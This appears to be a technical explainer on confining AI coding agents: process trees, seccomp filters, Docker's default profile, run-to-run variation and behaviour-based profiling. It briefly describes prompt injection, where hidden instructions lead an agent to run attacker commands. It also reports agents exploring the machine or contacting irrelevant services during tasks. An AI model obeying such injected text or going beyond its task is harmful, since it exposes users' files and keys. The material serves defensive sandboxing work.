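# Security risks of AI agents that generate and run their own code

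## How generated code becomes processes and system calls

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, such as a shell command, an ordinary program carries out the action, and the model receives the result before it generates the next request. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, install software and analyse data, and the agents write short programs and run them immediately as part of this work. "Generated code" usually means commands and scripts that a model writes during a run and that execute before anyone has read them. This code runs on a real computer with real permissions, so a mistake in it, or an instruction that an attacker has inserted, can delete files, leak passwords or damage the operating system.

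Linux operators have long confined untrusted software by limiting what it can request from the kernel, the core of the operating system. They commonly watch a program for a trial period, note which kinds of request it makes, and have the kernel refuse every other kind. This works tolerably for a web server, which does much the same thing every day, but badly for an agent, because the programs it starts and their order vary between runs. Engineers disagree about how to fix this. Some want to improve the observation, some prefer fixed kernel rules with a few decisions left to run time, and others would keep generated code away from the host's kernel altogether. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a model's text turns into running processes and how Linux filters the requests those processes make.

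### From a line of text to a tree of processes

The ordinary program around the model is the harness. It sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of the available actions, and gets text back. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a project no longer compiles. The model replies with a request to run one shell command:

```
python3 build.py 2>&1 | tail -n 40
```

So far the computer has only exchanged text with the model. The harness now has to start a process, which takes two steps on Linux. It first calls *fork*, which duplicates the running process, so two copies of the harness briefly exist, a parent and a child. The child then calls *execve*, which replaces its program with another loaded from disk, here the shell bash. The process keeps its process ID and most of its other attributes.

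bash reads the command and forks twice. One child loads Python, and the other loads *tail*, which keeps only the last forty lines of output. Python reads build.py, a script that the model wrote a few turns earlier. The script starts git, to see which files have changed, and then the C compiler gcc, which starts several helpers of its own. The result is a process tree, that is, a process together with everything it has started directly or through its descendants:

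```
harness
└── bash
    ├── python3 build.py
    │   ├── git diff
    │   └── gcc main.c
    │       ├── cc1          (compiles)
    │       ├── as           (assembles)
    │       └── collect2
    │           └── ld       (links)
    └── tail -n 40
```

One line of text produced nine processes below the harness, although the harness itself started only bash. When they finish, the harness adds the forty lines of output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, whose next command may produce a very different process tree.

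bash and Python are interpreters, programs that execute source text directly. The file that execve loads is the same trusted copy of Python whether the script sorts a list or empties a home directory. A check on which program is starting therefore gives little information about what it will do.

Each child starts with a copy of nearly everything its parent had. All nine processes run as the user who started the harness, so they can open any file that user can. They also receive the parent's environment variables, unless a program along the way supplies a new list. On a developer's machine, these named settings often include access keys for online services. Children inherit open files too, because fork copies them and execve keeps any that the program has not marked for closing. Python's standard module for starting programs closes everything except the three standard input and output streams,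 but bash does not. Any filters that the kernel applies to the parent's requests also apply to the child's.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, source file or error message, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The harness receives the resulting command in the same form as any other, so the attacker's processes join the same tree as the agent's other processes and inherit the same things.

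### System calls and seccomp

A process can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel, but to open a file, start a program or reach the network it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* describes one such request on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, where a program calls a C library function to open a file. The library puts the system call's number (257 for *openat*, which opens files) into one processor register and the arguments into others, then executes an instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode. The kernel looks up the number in a table and runs the matching routine.

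A function called in source code does not always make the system call of the same name. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, the C library's fork function calls *clone*, and its open function switched to *openat* in version 2.26. Some requests for the time of day reach the kernel on one machine but not on another. A list of permitted system calls can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the program.

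Seccomp, short for secure computing, is a check that the kernel makes on a system call before running the matching routine. Andrea Arcangeli added the original version to Linux in 2005 so that people could rent out spare processor time to strangers, according to rahalkar.dev. This version, called strict mode, allows a process only four calls: read from a file that is already open, write to one, exit, and return from a signal handler. The kernel kills a process that makes any other call. A program that only does calculations can run within these limits, but nothing in the tree above could start, because execve is not one of the four calls.

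Filter mode, added in 2012, replaces the fixed list with a small program, called a filter, that the operator supplies. The kernel runs the filter on every system call. Its input is a short record containing the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six argument values. The filter needs the architecture code because a 32-bit program and a 64-bit program can use the same number for different calls. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes failing to check this code as the biggest pitfall in writing filters. Most people write a seccomp profile, a readable list of rules that a library translates into a filter.

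For each call the filter returns one of a handful of results, which the manual page ranks from strictest to most lenient:

| Result | The system call | The process |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | does not run | ends at once, or loses the thread that made the call |
| Trap | does not run | receives a signal, which it can handle |
| Error | does not run | gets back an error code that the filter chose |
| Notify | waits | gets whatever answer a separate supervisor process gives |
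| Trace | waits | continues as an attached debugger decides |
| Log | runs | notices nothing, while the kernel records the call |
| Allow | runs | notices nothing |

After an error, unlike a kill, a program can report the problem or try something else. With an agent, the error message goes back to the model, which may try another approach. Logging is used to build profiles from observed behavior, and the Linux kernel documentation recommends it to developers who want to learn which calls their application needs. Notification lets an ordinary program make decisions at run time that a filter cannot make, and some designs for confining agents rely on it.

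### What a filter binds, and what it can read

If a filter permits fork and execve, every child process inherits it, and it stays in force when a process loads a new program. A harness can therefore fork and have the child install a filter before loading bash. The filter then restricts bash and the eight processes below it, but not the harness. However, this one filter must permit everything that bash, Python, git, the compiler and the linker need. The Chrome web browser avoids this problem by giving each kind of process its own filter, according to rahalkar.dev. The process that draws a web page may not open files, create sockets or start programs. Chrome's developers can be that strict because they wrote the process and know what it needs to do.

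A process can tighten its restrictions but cannot remove them. The manual page lists operations that set strict mode, add a filter or query what the kernel supports, but none that removes a filter. Adding a filter requires either administrative rights or a flag named *no_new_privs*, which prevents execve from ever giving the process more privileges than it has. Without this requirement, a user could start a privileged program under a filter that reports success when the program asks to give up its privileges, but does not carry out the request. The program would then keep its full privileges while running as if it had given them up. As a side effect, *sudo*, the usual command for acting as administrator, does not work in any descendant of a process that has set the flag.

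When several filters apply to a process, the kernel runs all of them on every system call and applies the strictest result, so generated code cannot loosen its restrictions by installing a permissive filter. A harness that already runs under someone else's profile can still add restrictions for the commands it starts.

The most serious limit is that a filter can't follow pointers. It receives a system call's six arguments only as numbers. This is enough for `socket`, which creates an endpoint for communication, because its first argument gives the address family (1 for connections within the machine, 2 for IPv4, 10 for IPv6). But the important argument to `openat` is a pointer to the file's name in memory, and the filter can read the pointer but not the name. Similarly, it can't read the network address passed to `connect` or the program name passed to `execve`. A filter therefore can't allow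 git while refusing gcc, or let a script open the project's files while blocking access to the user's keys.

Seccomp filters cannot follow pointers into a process's memory, by design. If they could, another thread could change a file name after the filter checked it but before the kernel used it, which would make the check worthless. According to the kernel documentation, this restriction protects seccomp from such races.

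### A small profile at work

A rule on a plain number is short. On Openwall's open-source security mailing list, Emily (2026) posted one that refuses the socket call when its first argument is 38, the family for the kernel's cryptographic functions. The following profile uses the same format to cut a process tree off from the internet:

```
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
  "syscalls": [
    {
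      "names": ["socket"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
      "errnoRet": 97,
      "args": [{ "index": 0, "value": 1, "op": "SCMP_CMP_NE" }]
    },
    {
      "names": ["ptrace"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_KILL_PROCESS"
    }
  ]
}
```

The kernel allows system calls by default. If a process calls *socket* with any first argument other than 1, the kernel returns error 97, meaning that it does not support the address family. The kernel kills any process that calls *ptrace*, which debuggers use to control other programs.

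The build from the example runs under this profile because neither the compiler nor *git diff* needs the network. If the model then edits the script to run *git fetch* to download a newer version of the project, git starts a helper program three levels below bash. The helper tries to open an internet socket and gets error 97. git exits with a failure, Python returns the message, and the model reads that the server is unreachable. The filter was in place before bash loaded, and it also applies to the helper. The profile could not allow downloads from only one code-hosting site, because the destination is behind the pointer in connect.

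A profile like this is a denylist, which permits everything except what it lists. *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends using an allowlist instead, which permits only what it lists. A denylist needs an update whenever Linux gains another dangerous call, and programs can often make a forbidden request in another way. For instance, the profile above does not block the other calls a program can use to obtain a socket.

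Allowlists also cause problems, because a list that suits one program can stop another from starting. *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, a tutorial for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, tries three profiles on a tiny web server that returns the same text for every request. With a profile that logs every call, the server runs and its calls appear in the system log. With one that refuses every call, the server crashes each time Kubernetes restarts it. The last profile allows 54 calls and refuses all others, and the server works and triggers no log entries. Those 54 calls would not be enough to run the build. They include *execve* and *clone* but not *fstat* and *newfstatat*, which Linux uses to examine a shared library before loading it, so on an ordinary system bash would stop before reading the command.

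### Docker's default profile

People usually start with the profile that ships with Docker, a widely used program for running software in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) describes every system call that remains open to a container as a possible entry point into that kernel.

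Docker applies its default seccomp profile to every container unless the user overrides it. The profile is an allowlist, and any call not on it returns an error. Docker says the profile disables around 44 calls out of more than 300 and describes it as "moderately protective". Most of the blocked calls are for system administration, such as mounting file systems, loading kernel modules, setting the clock, restarting the machine or creating new namespaces (the kernel feature that gives a container its separate view of the system). The profile also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for input and output, because attackers have used flaws in it to break out of containers. A 2024 copy of Docker's *profiles/seccomp/default.json* allows fork, execve, openat and connect, and the current documentation does not list them among the significant calls that the profile blocks.

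Docker changed its rules for sockets several times in 2026, partly because a seccomp filter cannot read data behind a pointer. In late April researchers disclosed a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface that let a process in a container tamper with files shared by the whole host. Docker (2026) recounts that its engineers changed the seccomp profile to block that interface's socket family by number. An older call, *socketcall*, can create the same sockets, but it stores the family number in memory and passes a pointer to it. A filter can read which operation is requested, such as creating a socket, but not the family, so it cannot block only the dangerous sockets. Version 29.4.2, released on 1 May, blocked socketcall altogether, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3, released five days later, allowed it again and moved the missing check to AppArmor and SELinux,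 two security modules that act when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call requested it. On hosts that use neither module, programs can still create the dangerous sockets through socketcall, and only a corrected kernel fixes the flaw. Docker's documentation still lists socketcall as blocked, although its release notes record the reversal. In September, according to the same notes, Docker added AppArmor and SELinux rules against another family that programs could still reach through socketcall, the one for communicating with virtual machines on the host. Since 16 November the seccomp profile has also blocked a group of obsolete socket families.

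All nine processes in the example build run under Docker's default profile as they would with no profile, and so does the *git fetch* that the small profile stopped. A script that read the user's access keys and sent them to a stranger would also run if the keys were inside the container and the container had a network connection, because the script needs only system calls that git also needs. According to the kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." The documentation describes seccomp as a tool for sandbox developers, for reducing the part of the kernel that a process can reach, and leaves the control of files and information to other mechanisms.

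## Why an agent starts different processes each time it runs

A web server handles different requests with code its programmers wrote in advance. A request for a page and a request to log in take different paths through the same program. If the server starts another program, its code or configuration names that program. The small server in the Kubernetes tutorial will keep needing the same system calls until somebody updates it.

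A harness is ordinary code too, but it passes the commands the model generates to a shell, and its own code puts almost no limit on what those commands do. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, compare agents to people at a keyboard rather than to conventional programs, because an agent's behavior depends on its prompt, which changes with every interaction. Agents differ from conventional programs in degree, since a server that builds other people's software also runs commands its own programmers never saw. But somebody wrote those commands beforehand, and building the same version twice normally runs the same commands, while an agent given the same task twice may run different ones.

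### What changes the process tree

The most obvious cause is that users ask for different things. In the build example, a question about a failed build led to nine processes below the harness, but a question about the project's license might need only *cat*, which prints a file. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for their own work. A tool call is the model's request for an action, such as running a command or reading a file. The median user request led to 2 tool calls, but one request in ten led to at least 30, and one in a hundred to at least 113.

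An agent can run different commands in response to identical requests because language models normally generate text with some randomness. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs it draws one using those probabilities. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave agents 500 programming tasks and ran each task ten times in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1 percent of their text. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, but runs in the study still diverged, only later. With one model, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th. Runs can diverge even at zero because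 rounding errors depend on how the hardware groups its calculations, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable.

In one of their examples, a difference in wording led the agent to give the operating system different commands. Two runs at temperature zero, on a task in the Django web framework, matched for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a certain class and the other with a plan to check the source code. Both next ran the search program *rg*, but one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The searches gave the model different text to work from, so the runs diverged further. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

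The results of earlier commands can also change which processes an agent starts. In the build example, the model's next command may start a package manager if the compiler reports a missing header file, or search the source code if the compiler reports an undefined function. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) treats an agent as a random function of its prompt and data, and allows for randomness in both the model's response and the output of its tools.

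In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) isolated the variation caused by the model by using ten simulated tools, for jobs such as email and scheduling, that always return the same output for the same input. Six models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times. The runs of a task mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. The arguments passed to the tools were less similar, at 0.69, and vague requests lowered this to 0.52. These differences had no significant effect on whether the agent succeeded. For a coding agent, however, they can change the process tree a great deal, because the shell is one tool and its argument is the entire command. Two runs could each call the shell three times and start no program in common except bash.

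Errors often make an agent repeat part of its process tree. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 programming tasks, 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5. They defined a retry loop as three or more consecutive shell commands that run the same test. These loops occurred in 97 percent of the GLM tasks and 85 percent of the Haiku tasks, and the longest had 56 attempts. Each attempt starts the test program and its descendants again, so the number of processes depends on how soon the model finds a working fix.

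The same command can also produce different process trees, depending on the state of the repository. If someone adds a second source file to the project in the build example, gcc starts its compiling and assembling helpers one more time. If nothing has changed since the last build, a tool such as *make* may not start the compiler at all. Running a project's tests also runs code from the packages the project depends on. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that an attacker who has tampered with the project or one of those packages can get code to run this way during normal work.

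Installing a package can start other programs because many package managers run scripts supplied by the package's authors. These scripts may compile code or download more files, so a new release of a package can change the process tree even if the model's command stays the same. *Sandlock* (2026) lists scripts from package registries among the code that agents routinely execute without human review. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, package installation took about 10 percent of the time that agents spent on shell commands.

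Some harnesses let the model hand part of a task to a sub-agent, another instance of the agent with its own conversation. Sub-agents run their own commands, and if several work at once, the order in which their processes start depends on timing. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes agents working on one large software project, reports 1,197 sub-agent invocations in 283 sessions. How much an agent delegates depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues found that sub-agents accounted for 17 percent of tool time with Haiku, while shell commands accounted for nearly all of it with GLM.

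Models also change often. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected between September 2025 and June 2026 involved 23 models. A new model may use different programs for the same job, and a new version of the harness may start different processes before the model issues any commands. *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times* describes a small test of what harnesses start unprompted. The company grith, which sells a security proxy for agents, asked Claude Code and Codex five times each to reply with the word "ok". Claude Code started a median of 4 processes and Codex a median of 111. Most of the Codex processes ran *lsb_release*, which reports the Linux distribution. It ran 112, 92, 104, 88 and 96 times in the five sessions, and grith could not explain why the number varied. Codex also started seven login shells per session, which run the user's personal startup files, so two developers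 with the same version of Codex could get different process trees. The test covered one machine and one version of each agent.

### How similar are repeated runs?

The most direct evidence comes from *AgentSpy*, by Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026). They built a system that records the system calls and network traffic of an agent and all its descendant processes, and can check them against security rules. They used it to monitor Codex on 77 tasks, run three times each, with three different models. Each run started from the same disk image in a fresh microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

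To compare two runs, Bühler and colleagues count how often each run starts each program, opens each file and contacts each host. They then divide each count by the total for its type, so that the programs in a run add up to 1, as do the files and the hosts. For runs *a* and *b* and one type of resource *T*, the similarity is

```
sim_T(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))
```

where each sum covers every resource *r* of that type in either run, and *p_a(r)* is the share of *r* in run *a*, or zero if it does not appear. Two runs score 1 if they use the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common. The overall similarity of two runs is the average over the three types, and the similarity of a set of runs is the average over all its pairs.

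One task gives the agent a bibliography with some invented entries, along with written instructions and helper scripts for checking citations, and asks for the titles of the invented entries. In three runs with the model glm-5.3-flash, the agent looked the entries up in online catalogs of research papers. In run 1, it made 145 connections to Crossref, 15 to OpenAlex and 15 to Semantic Scholar. In run 2, it made 125, 30 and 20. Both runs total 175 connections, so using counts gives the same result as using shares. Taking the smaller of the two runs' counts for each catalog gives 125 + 15 + 15 = 155, and taking the larger gives 145 + 30 + 20 = 195. The similarity for hosts is 155/195, or 0.79.

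The programs that each run started differed more:

| Program | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| python3.12 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| sed | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| curl | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| head | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Google Scholar script | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 other programs, combined | 25 | 45 | 52 |

For programs, runs 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.67, but run 3 has only 0.36 with either of them. The largest difference is *curl*, which fetches web pages. It accounts for about 29 percent of the program starts in run 3 and none in the other runs, so it adds about 0.29 to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top.

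Run 3 diverged from the others after Crossref returned only approximate matches for three suspicious entries. The agent used curl to search Bing and DuckDuckGo, but its script could not extract any titles from the pages. It then tried the Google Scholar script supplied with the task, which failed because a Python package was missing. Finally, it correctly judged the three entries to be fakes, partly because their identifiers looked wrong. All three runs passed all nine of the task's tests, so someone who looked at just the answers would not have known that only run 3 had searched the web.

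Repeated runs of the same task have a recognizable pattern, but they are far from identical. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60 across all 77 tasks. When Bühler and colleagues replaced one or two of the three runs with runs of the task with the least similar instructions, the average fell to 0.30. Each mixed set still contains one pair of runs from the same task, so if that pair scores about 0.60, two runs of unrelated tasks score only about 0.15. Across all three models, sets from a single task scored higher than mixed sets in 92.2 percent of comparisons.

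The figure of 0.60 probably overstates how similar runs are in everyday use. The request, model, harness and starting files were the same each time, so most of the causes above could not make the runs differ. The remaining causes were mainly randomness in the model, timing and the replies of outside services. The measure also ignores the order in which programs start. But it is too strict for judging a list of permitted system calls, because it counts differences in frequency. A run that starts Python ten times instead of five may score lower without needing any new permission.

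Bühler and colleagues also tested how well each type of resource distinguishes one task from another. For each task, they subtracted the higher of its two mixed-set averages from the similarity of its own runs. With gpt-5.6-terra, the average difference was 0.278 for files, 0.200 for programs and 0.266 for all three types combined. The combination failed to separate the fewest tasks, 4 of 77, against 8 for programs and 12 for files. Hosts were of limited use because in 46 tasks the agent contacted no host except the model provider. Programs could have a lower average than files because common tools such as Python and sed turn up in many unrelated tasks, so the result does not prove that programs vary more between runs.

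Two of the researchers inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed. In 16 of them, at least one run did something unrelated to the task, such as exploring the machine or contacting an irrelevant service. The steadier scores of newer models therefore don't show that they behave the same way in each run. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and extend web applications, the grade of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across three runs, against about 0.025 for two other Claude models. A steady grade shows that the agent's applications are equally good, but the agent can build them with different commands.

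### Running times, memory and process counts

Zheng and colleagues ran one of their tasks three times with the same setup. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different solutions that changed different numbers of files. Three runs of one task are little evidence, but Bühler and colleagues found a similar spread when they tested whether their monitoring slowed agents down. They ran each of twelve selected tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without. The standard deviation of the running time ranged from 7 to 85 percent of the median, and the monitoring made no significant difference.

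Zheng and colleagues found that peak memory differed by a factor of 13.7 between shell commands. Commands in a medical imaging project reached an average peak of 4 gigabytes, while those in a video streaming tool needed 291 megabytes. Test programs caused most of the large peaks, and git and file searches needed very little. The harness made the same kind of tool call in each case, so a log that records only "shell" would not show the difference. However, memory use doesn't show which system calls a program makes, and the study covered only one harness and one benchmark.

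In some sessions, an agent starts many programs in a short time. Hernández and Lo Prete of the security company Sysdig recorded one in which the agent completed five loops in ten seconds. In each loop, the harness started a new bash shell for one command. The user received a single response, but the recording contained 64 execve events, several outgoing network connections and a process tree several levels deep. This is only one session, and Sysdig sells monitoring software.

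A larger collection suggests that the session was unusually busy. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded Claude Code in containers to find out whether system calls reveal attacks. They include 1,225 sessions without an attack, covering a variety of requests:

| System call | Median session | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
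|---|---|---|---|
| execve | 7 | 24 | 63 |
| clone | 30 | 56 | 420 |
| openat | 633 | 1,832 | 7,652 |

Sysdig captured 64 execve events in ten seconds, more than the total for about 99 percent of these sessions. The comparison is rough, because King and colleagues used one small model and a fixed set of five tools. Still, ordinary sessions in their data vary widely. One in a hundred starts at least nine times as many programs as the median session and opens files at least twelve times as often.

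### What stays the same

The variation has limits, partly because the harness repeats the same loop whatever the task. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the harness used about 185 megabytes of memory early in a run with either model, and nearly all the changes in memory came from the programs it started. grith's results show that a harness can vary in its details, but nearly all the repeated processes in those results were copies of one command.

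The broad mix of tools is also fairly stable. More than 80 tools appear in the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, but the three most common account for over 80 percent of calls in Claude Code and 95 percent in Codex. Running commands is the most common use in both. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of sessions by agents that work on GitHub's servers, contains 28.5 million tool calls, of which 39.9 percent are file operations and 37.4 percent involve the shell. The work has a typical order too. According to Zheng and colleagues, agents do most of their reading in the first third of a run, run most of their shell commands in the middle and later parts, and make edits throughout.

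None of these studies measures how many distinct system calls an agent makes, or how that set changes from run to run. Bühler and colleagues compare programs, files and hosts, and leave many frequent system calls out of their log. King and colleagues record only 15 kinds of event. Programs that do unrelated jobs can still use many of the same system calls to load libraries, open files and write output. In the citation task, curl appeared in only one of the three runs, but Python had already contacted hosts in all three, so curl did not necessarily add a new system call.

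## The case for building a profile from observed behaviour

A profile recorded during a trial period could still fit an agent whose programs keep changing, if its system calls settle into a stable set. Engineers who favor this method also doubt that there is a practical alternative. Without a recorded profile, somebody has to choose the allowed calls by hand, and experienced programmers get the list wrong even for small programs whose source code they can read.

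### Writing the list by hand

Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, gave seven developers an hour to confine a 115-line C program with seccomp, which all of them had used before. The program checks every two seconds whether a port on a remote server is open, writes the result to a log file, and renames the file when it grows past 200 bytes. Six produced a working filter, and all six wrote an allowlist. The lists contained 9, 11, 11, 22, 26 and 27 system calls, although Alhindi and Hallett had expected similar solutions to such a simple task.

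Two developers left out *exit_group*, which ends a program, because they had checked the main loop but not what happens after an error. Two copied the output of *strace*, a tool that prints each system call a program makes, so their filters allowed calls that a program needs only while it loads. These filters permitted 15 unnecessary calls, including one that starts other programs. Many calls have no obvious counterpart in the source code. One developer used a debugger to find out where *lseek*, which moves to a position in a file, came from. Another found that the kernel had stopped the program because of *restart_syscall*, which the kernel uses to resume an interrupted pause, and could not reproduce the problem.

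Seven people are too few to generalize from, as Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge, but these were experienced developers with the full source code of a program far simpler than git or gcc. All six who succeeded also relied on observation, running the program under strace, adding rules, and running it again until it worked.

Observation can also miss system calls that a program needs if the trace is too short. One developer ran a program under strace and asked ChatGPT to turn the output into a filter. The filter failed after a few iterations because the log file had not grown large enough to be renamed during the trace, so the filter did not allow the *rename* call. Systematic versions of the method use planned tests to avoid such gaps.

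### From a trace to a filter

Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, describe the method for containers. They start a tool that records every system call a container makes, with the time, the process and the arguments. Then they run tests that exercise the container's functions, and copy the log at regular intervals to see when new calls stop appearing. A script reduces the log to a list of distinct calls, and another step turns each call into a rule that allows it. For the build example, a much shortened profile might look like this:

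```
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_LOG",
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["clone", "execve", "openat", "read", "write"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
    }
  ]
}
```

This profile is in logging mode, so it does not block anything yet. If the trial covered only builds, the first *git fetch* might add *socket* and *connect* to the log, and the operator could then decide whether to allow them. To enforce the profile, the operator replaces SCMP_ACT_LOG with SCMP_ACT_ERRNO. After that, the operator revises the list when the kernel blocks a legitimate call or a new version of the software needs different calls. Wan and colleagues go from testing to enforcement without the logging stage.

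Tests can never show that a program will not do something. Wan and colleagues, who adapted their method from work on Android apps, argue that enforcement provides this guarantee, because the kernel refuses any system call that the tests did not trigger. A gap in the tests may break a legitimate function, but it does not give an attacker another way into the kernel. The argument assumes that the software is harmless during testing. If a container is malicious from the start, the profile will also allow any malicious calls it makes during testing.

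Even a perfect trace can produce a profile that allows more system calls than the program needs. Wan and colleagues traced Docker's *hello-world* container, which prints a message and exits, and recorded 24 system calls. Only two came from the program. Docker's start-up code made the other 22 after the filter was in place, so the profile has to allow them for as long as the container runs.

### Learning what is normal for a program

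Researchers were building models of normal behavior from system calls before Linux had seccomp. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded the order of calls as well as their names. They give the example of a normal run that makes these eight calls:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

For each call, their database lists the calls that came one, two and three places later. After *read*, for example, *mmap* can come one or two places later and *open* three places later. Now suppose another run has *open* instead of *mmap* in fourth place. Four pairs of calls in this run have no match in the database, such as one *open* directly after another. For a trace of *L* calls and a look-ahead of *k* places, the largest possible number of mismatches is

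```
k × (L − (k + 1)/2) = 3 × (8 − 2) = 18
```

so the mismatch rate of this run is 4/18, or 22 percent.

Forrest and colleagues tried the method on *sendmail*, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding. sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls, but the database needed only about 1,500 entries to record the sequences of six calls. When they compared other common programs with this database, the mismatch rates ranged from about 5 to 32 percent. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail and on the printing program *lpr*. It only measured deviations and blocked nothing, so the study has no figures for permitted calls or blocked kernel flaws.

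Forrest and colleagues chose programs that run with administrator rights, partly because these can do the most damage and partly because they have "a limited range of behavior" that changes little over time. Most earlier intrusion detection systems had profiled users, who regularly run new programs and change their habits. An agent with a shell is more like those users than like a privileged program such as sendmail.

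### Fewer calls for containers

Wan and colleagues kept only the set of distinct system calls each container made, ignoring their order. They tested eight popular containers, four with databases and four with web servers. The containers made about 5.3 million system calls in total, but each used only 66 to 105 different ones. Docker's default profile allowed roughly 300, by the researchers' count. The list of calls stopped growing within one minute for six containers and within two minutes for the other two.

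Wan and colleagues then ran 30 ordinary tasks under the finished profiles, and the kernel blocked no calls. The tasks were fairly light. For the web servers, they were requests for pages that did and did not exist. The profiles slowed the databases by 0.6 to 2.1 percent, slightly less than Docker's longer default profile did. They did not test how many known kernel flaws the profiles would block. They later added finer-grained enforcement in *Practical and effective sandboxing for Linux containers* (2019).

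One of the eight containers had only the Python interpreter. Wan and colleagues considered it "useless" to build a profile for plain Python, because Python can make any system call and the resulting list would be too broad. They installed the Django web framework and profiled that instead. A coding agent often has a plain interpreter and a shell, and the model decides what to run on them.

### Reading the code instead of running it

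In *Confine*, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020) object that tests miss rare events no matter how long the tests run. They found three examples in the web server Nginx. Nginx deletes old files from its cache only when the cache is full, so a test that never fills the cache will not trigger *unlink*, the call that deletes files. It uses *lstat* only to display a directory's contents, and it uses *getsockopt* and *getsockname* only when an operator upgrades it without dropping connections.

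Confine analyzes code to find system calls that a test might not trigger. It first runs the container for 30 seconds to see which programs start. It then finds every C library function that those programs and their libraries can use, and works out which system calls each function can lead to. It also searches for system calls that programs make without the C library. The resulting list should include calls from error handling and other code that did not run during those 30 seconds.

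Ghavamnia and colleagues tested Confine on 150 Docker images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. It blocked at least 100 of 326 system calls for every image, at least 145 for more than half of the images, and as many as 219 in total for a single image. Blocking these calls neutralized 51 known kernel flaws in addition to the 25 that Docker's default profile already covered.

Confine still relies on observation to find out which programs a container runs. This is reasonable for a container that starts its main program within seconds and keeps running it until the container stops, and operators can add other programs by hand. An agent's harness starts git or curl only when the model's output calls for it, which may be long after the first 30 seconds.

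### Combining analysis with observation

Code analysis tends to allow too many system calls, because programs often choose which function to call while they are running and the analysis has to allow for every function that might fit. In *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025, first published in a journal in 2022), Zhan, Yu and colleagues combine analysis with checks at run time. They analyzed 100 C or C++ programs, including 80 common Linux tools and 20 programs from popular containers. The analysis left an average of 87 out of 335 system calls open, but the programs used an average of only 14 in test runs.

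Zhan and colleagues' system, sysverify, allows the system calls that a program makes often and checks the rest as they happen. For each rarely used call, a kernel module looks at the chain of functions that led to it and allows the call only if the analysis found that chain in the program's code. All 100 programs tested worked normally, with an average slowdown of about 1 percent. The checks protected the average program against about 71 known kernel flaws, which Zhan and colleagues report is 81 percent more than Confine did.

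BEACON, which Kang and colleagues built, improves the observation by running each container with different Docker options and workloads and recording its system calls each time. The database Redis, for example, needs extra system calls if someone starts its container with Docker's *--init* option, and others when it saves data to disk. A profile recorded from an idle Redis container would therefore break Redis in ordinary use.

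Testing every combination would take too long, so BEACON assumes that two conditions together need the calls that each needs separately. Kang and colleagues checked this assumption in 384 cases. The prediction was exact in 62.5 percent and off by one call in the rest.

In 15 selected images, varying the options revealed 11 percent more system calls on average, and varying the workload revealed 22 percent more. The effect was smaller across all the images tested. About half of 167 images used at least 5 percent more calls with the added options, and 39 percent of 71 images did so under the added workloads.

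BEACON also lets the operator choose how much function to give up for security. It calculates the share of tested conditions under which a container would still work:

```
F(E) = |{x in X : C(x) ⊆ E}| / |X|
```

Here *X* is the set of conditions, *C(x)* is everything the container needed under condition *x*, and *E* is everything the profile allows. If the profile covers seven out of ten conditions but leaves out a call needed in each of the other three, *F* is 0.7. A separate security score depends on the most severe known kernel flaw that an attacker could reach through the allowed calls. The operator sets a minimum for each score, and BEACON looks for a profile that meets both.

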